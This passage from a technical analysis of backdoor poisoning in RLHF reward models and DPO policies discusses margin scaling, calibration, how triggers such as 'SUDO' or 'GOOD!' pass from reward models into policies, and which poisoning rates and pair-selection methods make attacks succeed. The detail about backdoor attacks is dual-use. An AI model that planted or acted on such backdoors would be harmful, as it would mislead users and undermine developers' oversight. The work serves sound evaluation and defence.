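However, the formula fixes the scale only for models that satisfy its assumptions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a broader family under conditions that include setting a scale parameter to 1. Many reward models are trained with a different objective. For example, ArmoRM-8B predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them into one score, so its scores need not be related to the logarithm of a preference ratio.

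Even a small change to the usual loss can alter the scale of the margin, so two developers could train on the same human choices and get different margins. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), the loss for the Llama-2-Chat and UltraRM reward models subtracts an extra term from the score difference inside the sigmoid, and this term is larger when annotators judged one answer much better. If the extra term is 1, a pair with a margin of 2.5 has the same loss as a pair with a margin of 1.5 under the ordinary formula.

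Developers also have little reason to standardise the scale. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so its scores can be any order-preserving transformation of the true rewards. But an evaluator who wants to know how far a backdoor moved the scores has to account for the scale.

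Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies. Rando and Tramèr trained their models with the same loss on almost the same data, so their models of the same size probably have similar reward scales. Poisoning could still change the scale, since contradictory labels pull margins towards zero. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the spread of clean margins across the models.

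### Three ways to adjust for scale

One remedy is to divide the margin shift by the standard deviation of the model's clean margins. In the five-pair example this standard deviation is 1.36, so the mean shifts become −1.62 for Model A, −2.58 for Model B and −0.89 for Model C. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave these figures unchanged, because the shift and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold. The evaluator has to divide the triggered margins by the clean standard deviation too, because dividing them by their own would make Models A and C look the same again.

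The result still depends on the test pairs and on the model's accuracy. A test set full of near-ties has a small spread, which makes any shift look large, so comparisons between models need to use the same pairs. If clean margins follow a bell curve, exact inversion moves the average by about 1.3 standard deviations in a model with 74% clean accuracy and by about 3.3 in a model with 95%, so a complete backdoor would appear two and a half times as strong in the more accurate model.

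A single spread may not suit every prompt either. *InfAlign* (2024) examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness preferences. For each of ten random prompts, it compared the scores of 100 answers with their ranks. On most prompts the scores did not rise evenly with rank, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt. A margin of 1 could therefore separate a good answer from a poor one on one prompt and two middling answers on another. Evaluators could replace scores with ranks among many answers to the same prompt, but they would have to generate those answers and score them all again with the trigger.

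A second remedy is to convert margins into preference probabilities with the sigmoid function. Without the trigger, the model gives the human-preferred answer an average probability of 69%. With the trigger, the average falls to 31% in Model A, 14% in Model B and 47% in Model C. These figures distinguish all three models and are easy to interpret, since 50% means no preference.

The conversion is accurate only if the model's scores are on the right scale. If a developer had multiplied Model C's scores by ten, its triggered margin of −0.3 would become −3, and the formula would give the wrong answer a 95% chance of being preferred instead of 57%. Evaluators can test the scale by checking whether the model is calibrated. For example, among all the pairs where a calibrated model gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that answer 80% of the time.

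*WildReward* (2026) describes a way to correct a poorly calibrated scale. It fits the formula

confidence = sigmoid(a × score difference + b)

on half of a set of benchmark pairs, and measures on the other half how well the resulting probabilities match the model's actual accuracy. For the clean margins in the five-pair example, leaving out b, the best-fitting a is about 1.09. If all the scores were ten times as large, it would be about 0.109, and the probabilities would come out the same. Five pairs are far too few for a real fit, but the arithmetic is the same with thousands.

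If an evaluator always subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's, every pair has the same outcome, "chosen wins". The evaluator then has to leave out b, because the fit could otherwise keep raising it until every probability was 1. The fit should also use only clean pairs. On triggered pairs, the backdoored model confidently prefers answers that people rejected, so fitting a to those pairs would shrink the effect that the evaluator wants to measure.

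Even an accurate reward model needs this check. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four answers. Accurate models tended to be well calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety questions and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable requirements. They also show that calibration on picking the best of several items does not, in general, guarantee calibration on pairs. A model that does well on such a benchmark should therefore still be tested on pairs before its pairwise margins are converted.

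The same shift in margin changes the probability less when the margin is large. A fall from 6 to 3 lowers the preferred answer's probability from 99.8% to 95%, while an equal fall from 1.5 to −1.5 lowers it from 82% to 18%. A trigger can therefore greatly weaken strong preferences without reversing them and change the probabilities only slightly, so evaluators should report margins too.

The third remedy is to fit a straight line to the margin plot:

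triggered margin = intercept + slope × clean margin

A model that the trigger doesn't affect has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A has an intercept of 0 and a slope of −1, Model B has −3.5 and 1, and Model C has 0 and −0.1. The line distinguishes two effects that the mean shift mixes together. The slope shows how far the trigger inverts or weakens the model's preferences, and the intercept shows how far it pushes all the margins in one direction. The mean shift follows from both:

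mean shift = intercept + (slope − 1) × mean clean margin

For Model C this gives 0 + (−1.1 × 1.1), or −1.21, as before.

The slope needs no adjustment for scale, because both margins come from the same model in the same units. The intercept does, and dividing it by the spread of clean margins gives −2.58 for Model B. The slope is also closely related to the correlation:

slope = correlation × (spread of triggered margins ÷ spread of clean margins)

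If Rando and Tramèr scaled the two axes of their plot separately, the plot loses the ratio in brackets, which is 1 for Model A and 0.1 for Model C.

A fitted line with a slope of zero could mean that the trigger wiped out every preference, or that it inverted half the pairs and left the rest alone. Evaluators therefore need to report the spread of the triggered margins along with the slope. The triggered margins are about as widely spread as the clean ones if half the pairs were inverted, but all lie near zero if the preferences were wiped out. A few pairs with very large margins can also skew the slope. Random variation in the clean margins pulls the slope towards zero even when no backdoor exists. If a tenth of their variance were noise that changed whenever the evaluator altered the prompt, an unpoisoned model would have a slope of 0.9 instead of 1.

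Of the three methods, the fitted line describes the backdoor best, because it separates Models A, B and C and still works when the scale is unknown. Calibrated probabilities are easier to explain to someone who wants to know how confidently the model is wrong. Dividing by the clean spread is simple enough for a quick comparison, as long as the models have similar clean accuracy and are tested on the same pairs.

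### The numbers that describe an attack

Harmless text can also reverse rankings in reward models with no known backdoor. In one test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave five strong reward models a short context and two possible next sentences, one matching a stereotype and one contradicting it. Adding a plain instruction to continue the text with one more sentence changed between 13% and 23% of the rankings. In three of the five models, the overall balance between the two kinds of sentence hardly moved because changes in one direction offset changes in the other.

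Bare sentences are unusual inputs for a reward model, so its rankings may be more stable on ordinary prompts. Still, an evaluator who added a trigger to those pairs and found a flip rate of 20% would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Some rankings flip even when the text stays the same. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored identical inputs again and changed only the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once), 0.2% to 4.3% of the stereotype rankings changed. For the pronoun sentences, where some models' margins were tiny, 2% to 20% changed. Scoring the same clean pairs twice shows how many flips come from rounding errors alone.

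The choice of pairs can also distort margins. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* plots the triggered margins of Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 10% poisoning. Before any repair, all of them are negative, because the plot includes only pairs whose ranking the trigger reversed. Averaging these margins would overstate the strength of the backdoor. Evaluators need the margins of all the test pairs, including those that the model ranked wrongly without the trigger and those that the trigger failed to flip.

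The table below lists measures that together describe a trigger's effect, with their values in three reference cases. In the table, a is clean accuracy, M is the mean clean margin, S is the spread of clean margins, and q is the average probability that the model gives to the human-preferred answer when the trigger is absent.

| Measure with the trigger | Trigger has no effect | Trigger makes scores random | Trigger inverts every margin |
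|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered accuracy | a | 50% | 1 − a |
| Flip rate | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean triggered margin | M | 0 | −M |
| Mean margin shift | 0 | −M | −2M |
| Spread of triggered margins | S | any value | S |
| Slope of the fitted line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Intercept of the fitted line, divided by S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average probability of the preferred answer | q | 50% | 1 − q |

A report also has to state the values of a, M, S and q, and the poisoning rate if it is known. An intercept far from zero matches none of the three cases and indicates a uniform push against the preferred answers, as in Model B.

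Evaluators should compute these measures for both the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one trained the same way, testing each with the trigger and with a control string. The control string should be about as long and as odd-looking as the trigger and appear in the same place. Length matters most when the added text goes into only one of the answers. In a test where the two answers described everyday situations, all five of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's models tended to favour the longer one.

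Suppose the poisoned model's mean shift is −1.6 clean standard deviations with the trigger and −0.2 with the control string, while the unpoisoned model's shifts are −0.1 and −0.2. In the poisoned model, the trigger lowers the average margin by 1.4 more than the control string does. In the unpoisoned model, it lowers the margin by 0.1 less. Evaluators can attribute the difference, 1.5 standard deviations, to the poisoning.

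Each of these figures should have a confidence interval. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compute theirs by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test set's pairs with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. When several comparisons share the same sentences, they resample those comparisons together. A backdoor evaluator should likewise keep a pair's clean, control and triggered margins together in every draw, because all three depend on the same two answers. These intervals don't include variation between training runs.

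## Whether a strong reward-model backdoor reaches the trained model

People who use a language model see its answers, not the reward model's scores, so a backdoor in the reward model reaches them only if policy training carries it over. Rando and Tramèr tested this in 2023 by training policies with their poisoned reward models. Randomly poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to damage the reward model, but the backdoor appeared in the policy only at 5%.

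### Testing the policy's answers

The reward models in these runs had 7 billion parameters, and the policies had 7 or 13 billion. In the main runs, PPO made one pass over the training prompts. Rando and Tramèr then drew 224 random prompts from the test set and copied each with "SUDO" added at the end. The policies answered by greedy decoding, always writing the most probable next word or word fragment. A 7B reward model trained on clean data scored the answers, and a lower score meant a more harmful answer.

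Rando and Tramèr deleted the trigger from the prompt before scoring. The clean reward model therefore scored two answers to the same prompt, and any difference in score had to come from the answers. If they had left the trigger in, the comparison would have mixed the trigger's effect on the policy with any effect an odd word has on the clean reward model's scores.

They also ran three controls. PPO with a clean reward model raised scores well above those of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so PPO does change behaviour. Adding "SUDO" to the prompts of an unpoisoned policy made its answers no more harmful. Supervised fine-tuning alone, on data with 5% and 10% poison, produced no backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. The main runs also had poisoned answers in their fine-tuning data, so this last control was needed to check whether fine-tuning alone could explain the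 backdoor.

Policies trained with poisoned reward models showed the backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate and showed it more strongly at 10%, for both policy sizes. Their average score on prompts without the trigger stayed level as the poisoning rate rose.

These results are plots of scores and include no attack success rate, so the 5% threshold is a judgement made by eye. A backdoor that worked on 5% of the triggered prompts would affect about 11 of the 224 answers, and a reader could easily miss them in a spread of scores.

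A level average score on clean prompts is also weaker evidence of stealth than it looks. Rando and Tramèr list sample answers, and for the first three prompts without the trigger, they show only an ellipsis for both policies at 10% poisoning. If the dots are the whole output, the clean reward model rated near-empty replies as harmless, though anyone reading them would have noticed that the model was broken. The unpoisoned baseline was not much better, since the 7B version answered two of the same three prompts with "Sorry, what?". Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training could easily degenerate into useless text.

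### Similar reward models, different policies

The table sets the 7B policy results beside the triggered accuracy of the corresponding reward models.

| Poisoned pairs | Passes of PPO | Reward model's triggered accuracy | Backdoor in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, random | 1 | 38.2% | No |
| 3%, random | 2 | 38.2% | Yes, but weaker than at 5% |
| 3%, single topic | 1 | 30.2% | Yes, mainly on that topic |
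| 4%, random | 1 | 30.4% | No |
| 5%, random | 1 | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10%, random | 1 | 27.2% | Yes, stronger than at 5% |

Triggered accuracy does not predict which policies end up with a backdoor. The random attacks at poisoning rates of 4% and 5% differ by 2.2 points in triggered accuracy, which is within sampling error, yet only the 5% attack reached the policy. Between 1% and 4%, triggered accuracy fell by 11.9 points without producing a visible backdoor. The single-topic attack at 3% succeeded while the random attack at 4% failed, although their triggered accuracies differ by only 0.2 points.

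The jump between 4% and 5% occurred in both policy sizes, but the two results may not be independent. The 13B policies also trained against 7B reward models, probably the same ones. If the reward model at 4% was unusually weak, or the one at 5% unusually strong, that chance difference would have affected both policies.

Raising the poisoning rate also affects policy training. Rando and Tramèr reused the preference prompts for PPO, so every poisoned pair also added a triggered prompt to that stage. Their dataset has about 42,500 pairs, which gives roughly 1,700 triggered prompts at a 4% poisoning rate and 2,130 at 5%. They note that more poison makes the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings and also increases how often the policy can receive a high score for a harmful answer. The jump at 5% therefore can't be attributed to larger reversed margins alone.

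The run with two passes comes closest to separating the two effects. Its reward model had the same 3% of poison as in the failed run, but the policy was trained on each prompt twice and the backdoor appeared, so more training against an equally poisoned reward model can evidently be enough. This policy was trained on triggered prompts about 2,550 times, more often than the policy at 5% was in its single pass, yet its backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen. But the reward model in the 5% run also had a stronger backdoor, with a triggered accuracy 10 points lower, and that could explain the difference equally well.

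The single-topic attack shows the role of the prompts more clearly. Its reward model misranked triggered pairs across the whole test set, but the policy's backdoor worked well on the poisoned topic and spread little to others. During PPO, the trigger appeared only in prompts about that topic. If triggered prompts on other topics had been included, the reward model would probably have rewarded harmful answers to those too.

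If a developer trained the policy on different prompts from the reward model's, none containing the trigger, training would never activate the reward model's backdoor. Rando and Tramèr assume that the two models share training prompts, and they call this assumption crucial. Someone testing only the reward model therefore also needs to know which prompts the developer will use to predict how much of the backdoor will reach the policy.

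An experimenter would isolate the effect of the margin by keeping the policy's prompts fixed and using reward models with different triggered margins. They would isolate the effect of exposure by keeping one reward model and varying the number of triggered prompts.

Triggered accuracy also comes from answer pairs that Anthropic collected with its own models in 2022, whereas PPO uses the reward model's scores for answers the new policy writes. A reward model could reverse its ranking of the old pairs and still barely distinguish between the new answers. Rando and Tramèr list this as a limitation, because an attacker could not choose prompts to suit the particular model under attack.

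### How far a reversed margin should move the policy

A short derivation shows why the size of the triggered margin matters so much more to the policy than its sign. For one prompt p, policy training looks for answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(p, y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers y. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π_ref, which is the model that training started from. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how heavily each unit of divergence counts against the reward.

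Now define a candidate solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(p, y) / β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, so it is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore π*. Comparing a bad answer with a good one removes Z:

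log[π*(bad) / π*(good)] = log[π_ref(bad) / π_ref(good)] + [r(p, bad) − r(p, good)] / β

The bad answer's log-odds in the trained model equal its log-odds in the reference model plus its reward advantage divided by β. If people preferred the good answer and the prompt contains the trigger, the reward advantage is the negative of the triggered margin.

The next table illustrates the formula with an invented case that has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the bad answer odds of 1 to 1,000, and β is 0.1.

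| Reward advantage of the bad answer | Amount added to its log-odds | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.69 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 96% |

Every row after the first counts as a reversed ranking if the reward model preferred the good answer without the trigger. With an advantage of 0.1, the policy would still almost never give the bad answer. As the advantage rose from 0.5 to 1, the policy would go from giving the bad answer occasionally to giving it nearly every time, but triggered accuracy and the flip rate would stay the same.

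The same calculation distinguishes Models A and C, two of the three invented reward models in the discussion of margins. They had identical flip rates, but their mean triggered margins were −1.1 and −0.11. If a typical pair has its model's mean margin, the ideal policy would give the bad answer 98% of the time under Model A and 0.3% of the time under Model C.

A moderate rise in the margins could therefore produce a sudden change like the one between 4% and 5% poisoning. Greedy decoding would make the change sharper. In the two-answer case, a policy that always picks the likelier answer gives no bad answers at an advantage of 0.5 and only bad answers at an advantage of 1. If evaluators sampled many answers to each prompt, they would instead see the bad answer become gradually more common. Rando and Tramèr published their margins only in normalised form, so readers can't check whether the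 reward advantage crossed such a threshold.

In the formula, multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by ten, because only the ratio of the scores to β matters. An evaluator can therefore estimate how far a trigger could push the policy by dividing the triggered margin by the β of the planned training run. This works whatever scale the scores have, but the evaluator has to use the scores as the training code receives them, after any rescaling.

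The calculation compares only two answers, but a real policy chooses among a vast number. The result therefore depends on the rewards of all the plausible answers, and a third with an even higher reward could displace both. The formula also omits a term in Rando and Tramèr's training objective that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

### When the policy never tries the bad answer

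PPO can fall well short of this optimum because it learns only from answers that the policy writes. A harmful answer that the reward model would score very highly has no effect on training if the policy never produces it. The dishonest annotator can't write answers, so they can't supply one.

Such answers could be scarce at the odds used in the previous example. Suppose that the policy writes one answer to each triggered prompt and that each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. At 0.5% poisoning there are about 212 triggered prompts, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in a full pass is about 19%. At 5% poisoning it is about 88%. If the chance per answer were 1 in 100,000, a full pass at 5% poisoning would produce a harmful answer only about 2% of the time, however large the reward for it. Meanwhile, the reward model keeps rewarding harmless answers to ordinary prompts,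 and the policy may learn to answer triggered prompts harmlessly too before it ever finds that harmful answers to them are rewarded. This too is only an illustration, since Rando and Tramèr do not report how often their starting models gave harmful answers.

Later experiments fit this account. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned their models to refuse harmful requests, so compliant answers were presumably rare when PPO began. That could explain why their attack on the reward model alone failed. They also poisoned the fine-tuning stage by replacing 90 of the refusals with harmful answers to triggered prompts.

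| | Clean reward model | Reward model with 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | No attack | No meaningful success |
| 90 poisoned refusals | Near zero after PPO | Attack succeeds |

The 90 examples alone made the model comply with more than 90% of triggered requests before PPO. PPO with a clean reward model then cut that rate to nearly zero, while PPO with the poisoned one kept the backdoor working. In the formula, the poisoned fine-tuning raised the bad answer's reference odds, and the poisoned reward model gave it an advantage. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers from the start of PPO, so the poisoned reward model could reward them.

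An ideal optimiser could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that a lack of harmful samples caused the failures. Suppose the bad answer's log-odds on triggered prompts start at −14, poisoned fine-tuning adds 16, a clean reward model subtracts 10 and a poisoned one adds 10. The bad answer's probability is then about 2% with the poisoned reward model alone, 0.03% with poisoned fine-tuning followed by a clean reward model, and almost 100% with both attacks. Experimenters could find out whether a lack of harmful samples was the cause by recording how often the policy writes harmful answers to triggered prompts during PPO and what score each one receives.

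Sanderson and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's statement that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. The starting models may explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's conversations, without a separate set of refusals, and their models may have been more likely to give harmful answers. The models also differed in family and size. When Sanderson and colleagues tested the reward-model attack by itself, they used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Either way, an evaluator needs to test the starting policy on triggered prompts as well as the reward model.

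### Training on the pairs directly

DPO, the method that skips the separate reward model, removes the sampling problem, because each poisoned pair already contains the answer the attacker wants. The method follows from the same derivation. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(p, y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The first term on the right, computed with the policy under training in place of π*, is the implicit reward. The second cancels out of the margin, which leaves this loss for DPO:

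loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Evaluators can therefore compute reward margins, triggered margins and flip rates for a DPO policy too, if they have the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, the implicit rewards all start at zero and then measure how far training has moved each answer's probability.

But a policy can have a positive implicit margin for an answer and still be unlikely to write it. In the two-answer case with reference odds of 1 to 1,000 and β at 0.1, a policy with an implicit margin of 0.5 in the bad answer's favour has a 13% chance of giving that answer.

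The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows how wide the gap can be. The trigger was any prompt about AI, whatever its wording, and the backdoor was meant to make the model express a negative view of AI that the user hadn't asked for. In each poisoned pair, the answer labelled "chosen" expressed such a view, while the other gave similar information without it. Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B each went through one pass of DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

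| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs with the attacker's answer more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Attack success on new prompts, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both attacks look almost complete on the pairs, where they score above 98%, and Qwen's looks slightly stronger. But in what the models wrote, both attacks failed on most prompts, and Qwen's was much weaker than the other. The order may have reversed by chance, since there were only two models with one run each. Even so, scores this close to 100% leave little room to distinguish the attacks.

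The margin in this experiment is the difference between the two answers' plain log-probabilities, whereas the implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. If training raised an answer's probability from a thousandth of its rival's to a tenth, that answer's implicit margin over the rival would be positive while its plain margin was still negative. The plain margin is the stricter test here, because any pair whose plain margin went from negative to positive must also have a positive implicit margin. At least 92% of Pythia's pairs and 98% of Qwen's made that change, so switching to implicit rewards would not close the gap between preference and behaviour.

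One cause of the gap may be that DPO rewards a change in the relative probability of two answers. Suppose a model initially gives the exact wording of the attacker's answer a probability of 1 in 10 million and the alternative 1 in 100,000. After training, the probabilities are 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The preference has reversed, and the attacker's answer is now ten times as probable as the alternative, but the model will almost always write something else. Whether what it writes is hostile to AI depends on how far the training generalizes to other wordings. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers a similar explanation and contrasts DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the target answer. In its supervised experiments, on other tasks and mostly other models, the attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs.

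The other possible cause is that the models learned the training pairs without learning a rule that carries over to new prompts. Measuring margins on new pairs would test this. If the margins were just as positive there, the models would be ranking the preferred answers higher without writing such answers themselves. Sampling answers to the training prompts would also test it. If the models expressed the negative view on those prompts but not on new ones, they would have failed to generalise.

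### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first released in 2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested Rando and Tramèr's kind of attack on DPO, using the same Anthropic data. They compared poisoning random pairs with poisoning the pairs on which a cleanly trained DPO model has the largest implicit margin. Their main measure is the gap between the scores a clean reward model gives a policy's answers to 200 prompts with and without the trigger. A larger gap means that the trigger makes the answers more harmful. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B.

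| Poisoning rate | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | −0.04 | 1.32 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 0.41 | 5.42 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.12 | 4.93 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO needs only 0.5% poison and PPO at least 4%, but the DPO figure is for selected pairs and the PPO figure is for random pairs. With random pairs, DPO barely responded at 0.5%, and they put the threshold for both methods at around 4% to 5%. They also trained both methods on 10% random poison, giving DPO two passes to match PPO's one pass for the reward model and one for the policy. The results were similar, but 10% is well above both thresholds, so the test could not have revealed a moderate difference between the two methods.

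The 0.5% figure also depends on the model and the metric. After five passes on Llama 2, GPT-4's harmfulness ratings of the answers were almost the same for 0.5% selected poison (3.42 out of 5) and 4% random poison (3.43). Measured with the clean reward model, the gaps for the same two policies were 2.46 and 3.02. On Gemma 7B the gaps were 2.49 and 5.25, so the selected attack had less than half the effect of the random one.

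For Llama 2 after two passes, the gap produced by random poison jumped from 0.41 at 4% to 2.12 at 5%, similar to the jump in Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs. DPO does not have to sample the harmful answer, so a shortage of samples can't explain the jump here. But the other models didn't show it. Mistral 7B had nearly equal gaps at the two rates, 1.63 and 1.57, and Gemma already had a gap of 4.72 at 4%. The threshold near 5% may therefore be specific to particular models and training lengths, and partly due to chance. Random poison at 0.1% gave Llama 2 a gap of 0.35, larger than at 0.5% or 1%, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

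Lowering β made the DPO backdoor stronger. This matches the formula for the ideal policy, in which the same reversed margin moves the log-odds further when β is small. More passes over the data usually strengthened the backdoor too, as they had for PPO.

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists carefully selected poisoned pairs because it learns in two steps, first a reward model and then a policy. Their evidence about PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr's selective attacks. The detailed results of those attacks concern the reward model, so the policy step needs a separate test with selected pairs.

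Sanderson and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between the methods under random poison. On their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with clean fine-tuning, poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%, while poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect after PPO. Their models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and DPO's ready-made harmful answers should help an attacker most in that case. In the DPO runs, the effects of poisoning the fine-tuning data and the DPO data also added up, and neither depended on the other. Poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs produced a high success rate in fewer training steps than poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone.

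A theoretical comparison points the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many preference pairs an attacker must add to steer a model to a chosen target policy. They proved that

pairs needed for DPO ≥ κ × pairs needed for RLHF

where κ grows with the distance between the target policy and the reference model. The further the attacker wants to move the model, the more resistant DPO becomes relative to RLHF.

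The theorem and the experiments cover different situations. Nika and colleagues assume that RLHF finds the exact best policy for its reward model, which removes the sampling problem that seems to protect PPO in practice. Their attacker knows the whole set-up and can construct answers with any features the attack requires, and the analysis contains no trigger. The inequality is only a lower bound. When κ is less than 1, DPO could still need fewer poisoned pairs than RLHF. When the honest dataset is large compared with the distance to the target, κ falls to zero or below and the bound gives no information.

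## Whether the measures hold for other kinds of attack

Most of the results so far come from attacks that put a fixed string in the prompt. An evaluator can add that string to any test pair, both answers share it, and the human labels give the ranking that the attacker wants to reverse. In other attacks, at least one of these conditions fails. An evaluator can still detect them using scores with and without the trigger, but has to compare those scores differently, and the value that means "no backdoor" changes too.

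### A trigger inside one answer

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* tests a backdoor whose trigger is part of an answer. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets of human preferences. They altered 1% of the training samples by putting either "GOOD!" or "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" in front of an answer and labelling that answer as preferred. At test time, they put the trigger in front of only the answer that people had rejected. Their attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model then ranked the rejected answer higher.

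The baseline for this rate is the model's ordinary error rate, because the model already ranks some rejected answers above the chosen ones without any trigger. The table gives results for the 7B LLaMA model poisoned with "GOOD!". The last column is an estimate that assumes clean margins follow a bell curve and the trigger adds the same amount to every answer's score.

| Dataset | Wrong rankings without the trigger | Wrong rankings with it | Estimated boost to the score, in standard deviations of the clean margin |
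|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 33.5% | 84.3% | 1.4 |
| Translation | 29.9% | 86.8% | 1.6 |
| Summaries | 21.0% | 83.3% | 1.8 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 17.2% | 87.6% | 2.1 |

The success rates on Stack Exchange and on tweets differ by only 3.3 percentage points, but the trigger had to overcome much larger margins on the tweets. Its estimated boost is about one and a half times as large on tweets as on Stack Exchange.

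Shen and colleagues give no attack success rate for the unpoisoned models, so part of the boost could come from the text itself. An unpoisoned reward model might give a higher score to an answer that opens with praise, or to a longer one. The effect is unlikely to be large enough to explain an 85% success rate, but it would matter for a weaker backdoor.

The average clean accuracy also masks small losses on individual datasets. For the LLaMA model poisoned with the sentence trigger, the average is 75.2%, against 75.3% without poison. Accuracy fell by 1.7 to 2.0 points on three of the datasets, and the average stayed almost the same only because accuracy on tweets rose from 83.5% to 88.7%. There is no obvious reason why poisoning would cause such a rise, so it may be chance or a misprint.

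For this design, the boost b is the most direct measure:

b = r(p, trigger + answer) − r(p, answer)

An evaluator can compute the boost b, the increase in reward from adding the trigger, for any single answer without a human label. If only the rejected answer contains the trigger, the margin falls from its clean value m to m − b. If both answers contain the trigger and b is the same for both, the boost cancels and the margin stays at m. An evaluator who added the trigger to both answers, or to the prompt, and measured only the margin could therefore miss the backdoor.

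These experiments test only the reward model, and a trigger in the answer would affect a policy differently from a trigger in the prompt. The policy writes the answers, so it could learn to get a higher reward by starting every answer with "GOOD!". It would first have to write the phrase by chance during training, which may never happen if the phrase is unusual. If it did learn this, users would see the phrase in answers to ordinary prompts. An evaluator should therefore count how often the policy writes the trigger, as well as measure the quality of its answers.

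### A common word and a goal other than harm

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a trigger that already occurred in clean data, a question beginning with "How". The attacker wanted longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token. The simulated annotator added no text and only swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs in a harmlessness dataset. All of these pairs were "How" questions for which people had preferred the shorter answer.

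Wang and colleagues compared choosing the pairs at random with RankPoison, which favoured pairs whose responses differed greatly in length but received similar scores from a clean reward model. For each method, they trained a 7B LLaMA reward model and then a policy with PPO.

| Training data | Test prompts | Reward model ranks the longer answer higher | Reward model agrees with people on safety | Policy's average answer, in tokens | Policy's harmful answers |
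|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | "How" | 32.9% | 71.0% | 65.3 | 1.9% |
| Unpoisoned | Other | 43.6% | 69.7% | 62.3 | 8.5% |
| Random swaps | "How" | 58.6% | 62.7% | 67.1 | 9.7% |
| Random swaps | Other | 44.0% | 70.1% | 61.3 | 19.6% |
| RankPoison | "How" | 64.8% | 60.2% | 80.8 | 2.6% |
| RankPoison | Other | 44.3% | 70.1% | 71.1 | 14.3% |

An evaluator can't delete "How" from a question and leave the rest intact, so the two groups contain different prompts. They also differed before any poisoning. The unpoisoned reward model favoured the longer answer on 32.9% of the "How" pairs and 43.6% of the others. Comparing the two groups within the RankPoison model gives a gap of 20.5 points, which is too small because the "How" group started 10.7 points lower. The evaluator has to subtract the change on other prompts from the change on triggered ones:

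(64.8 − 32.9) − (44.3 − 43.6) = 31.2 points

The same correction makes the policy's backdoor look weaker. RankPoison lengthened the answers to "How" questions by 15.6 tokens and all other answers by 8.8, so more than half of the effect appeared without the trigger. Wang and colleagues report that the poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than the unpoisoned one on 70.15% of "How" questions and 54.37% of other prompts. Two policies trained on the same clean data would each write the longer answer about half the time, or less often if some answers tied. Comparing a second unpoisoned policy with the first would give the exact baseline.

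Triggered accuracy is the wrong measure for this attack. At 60.2%, it is well above the 50% of a random ranking, so the backdoor would seem not to reverse anything. But the attacker wanted long answers to win, whichever answer people preferred. An evaluator should define the margin by the attacker's goal:

target margin = r(p, longer answer) − r(p, shorter answer)

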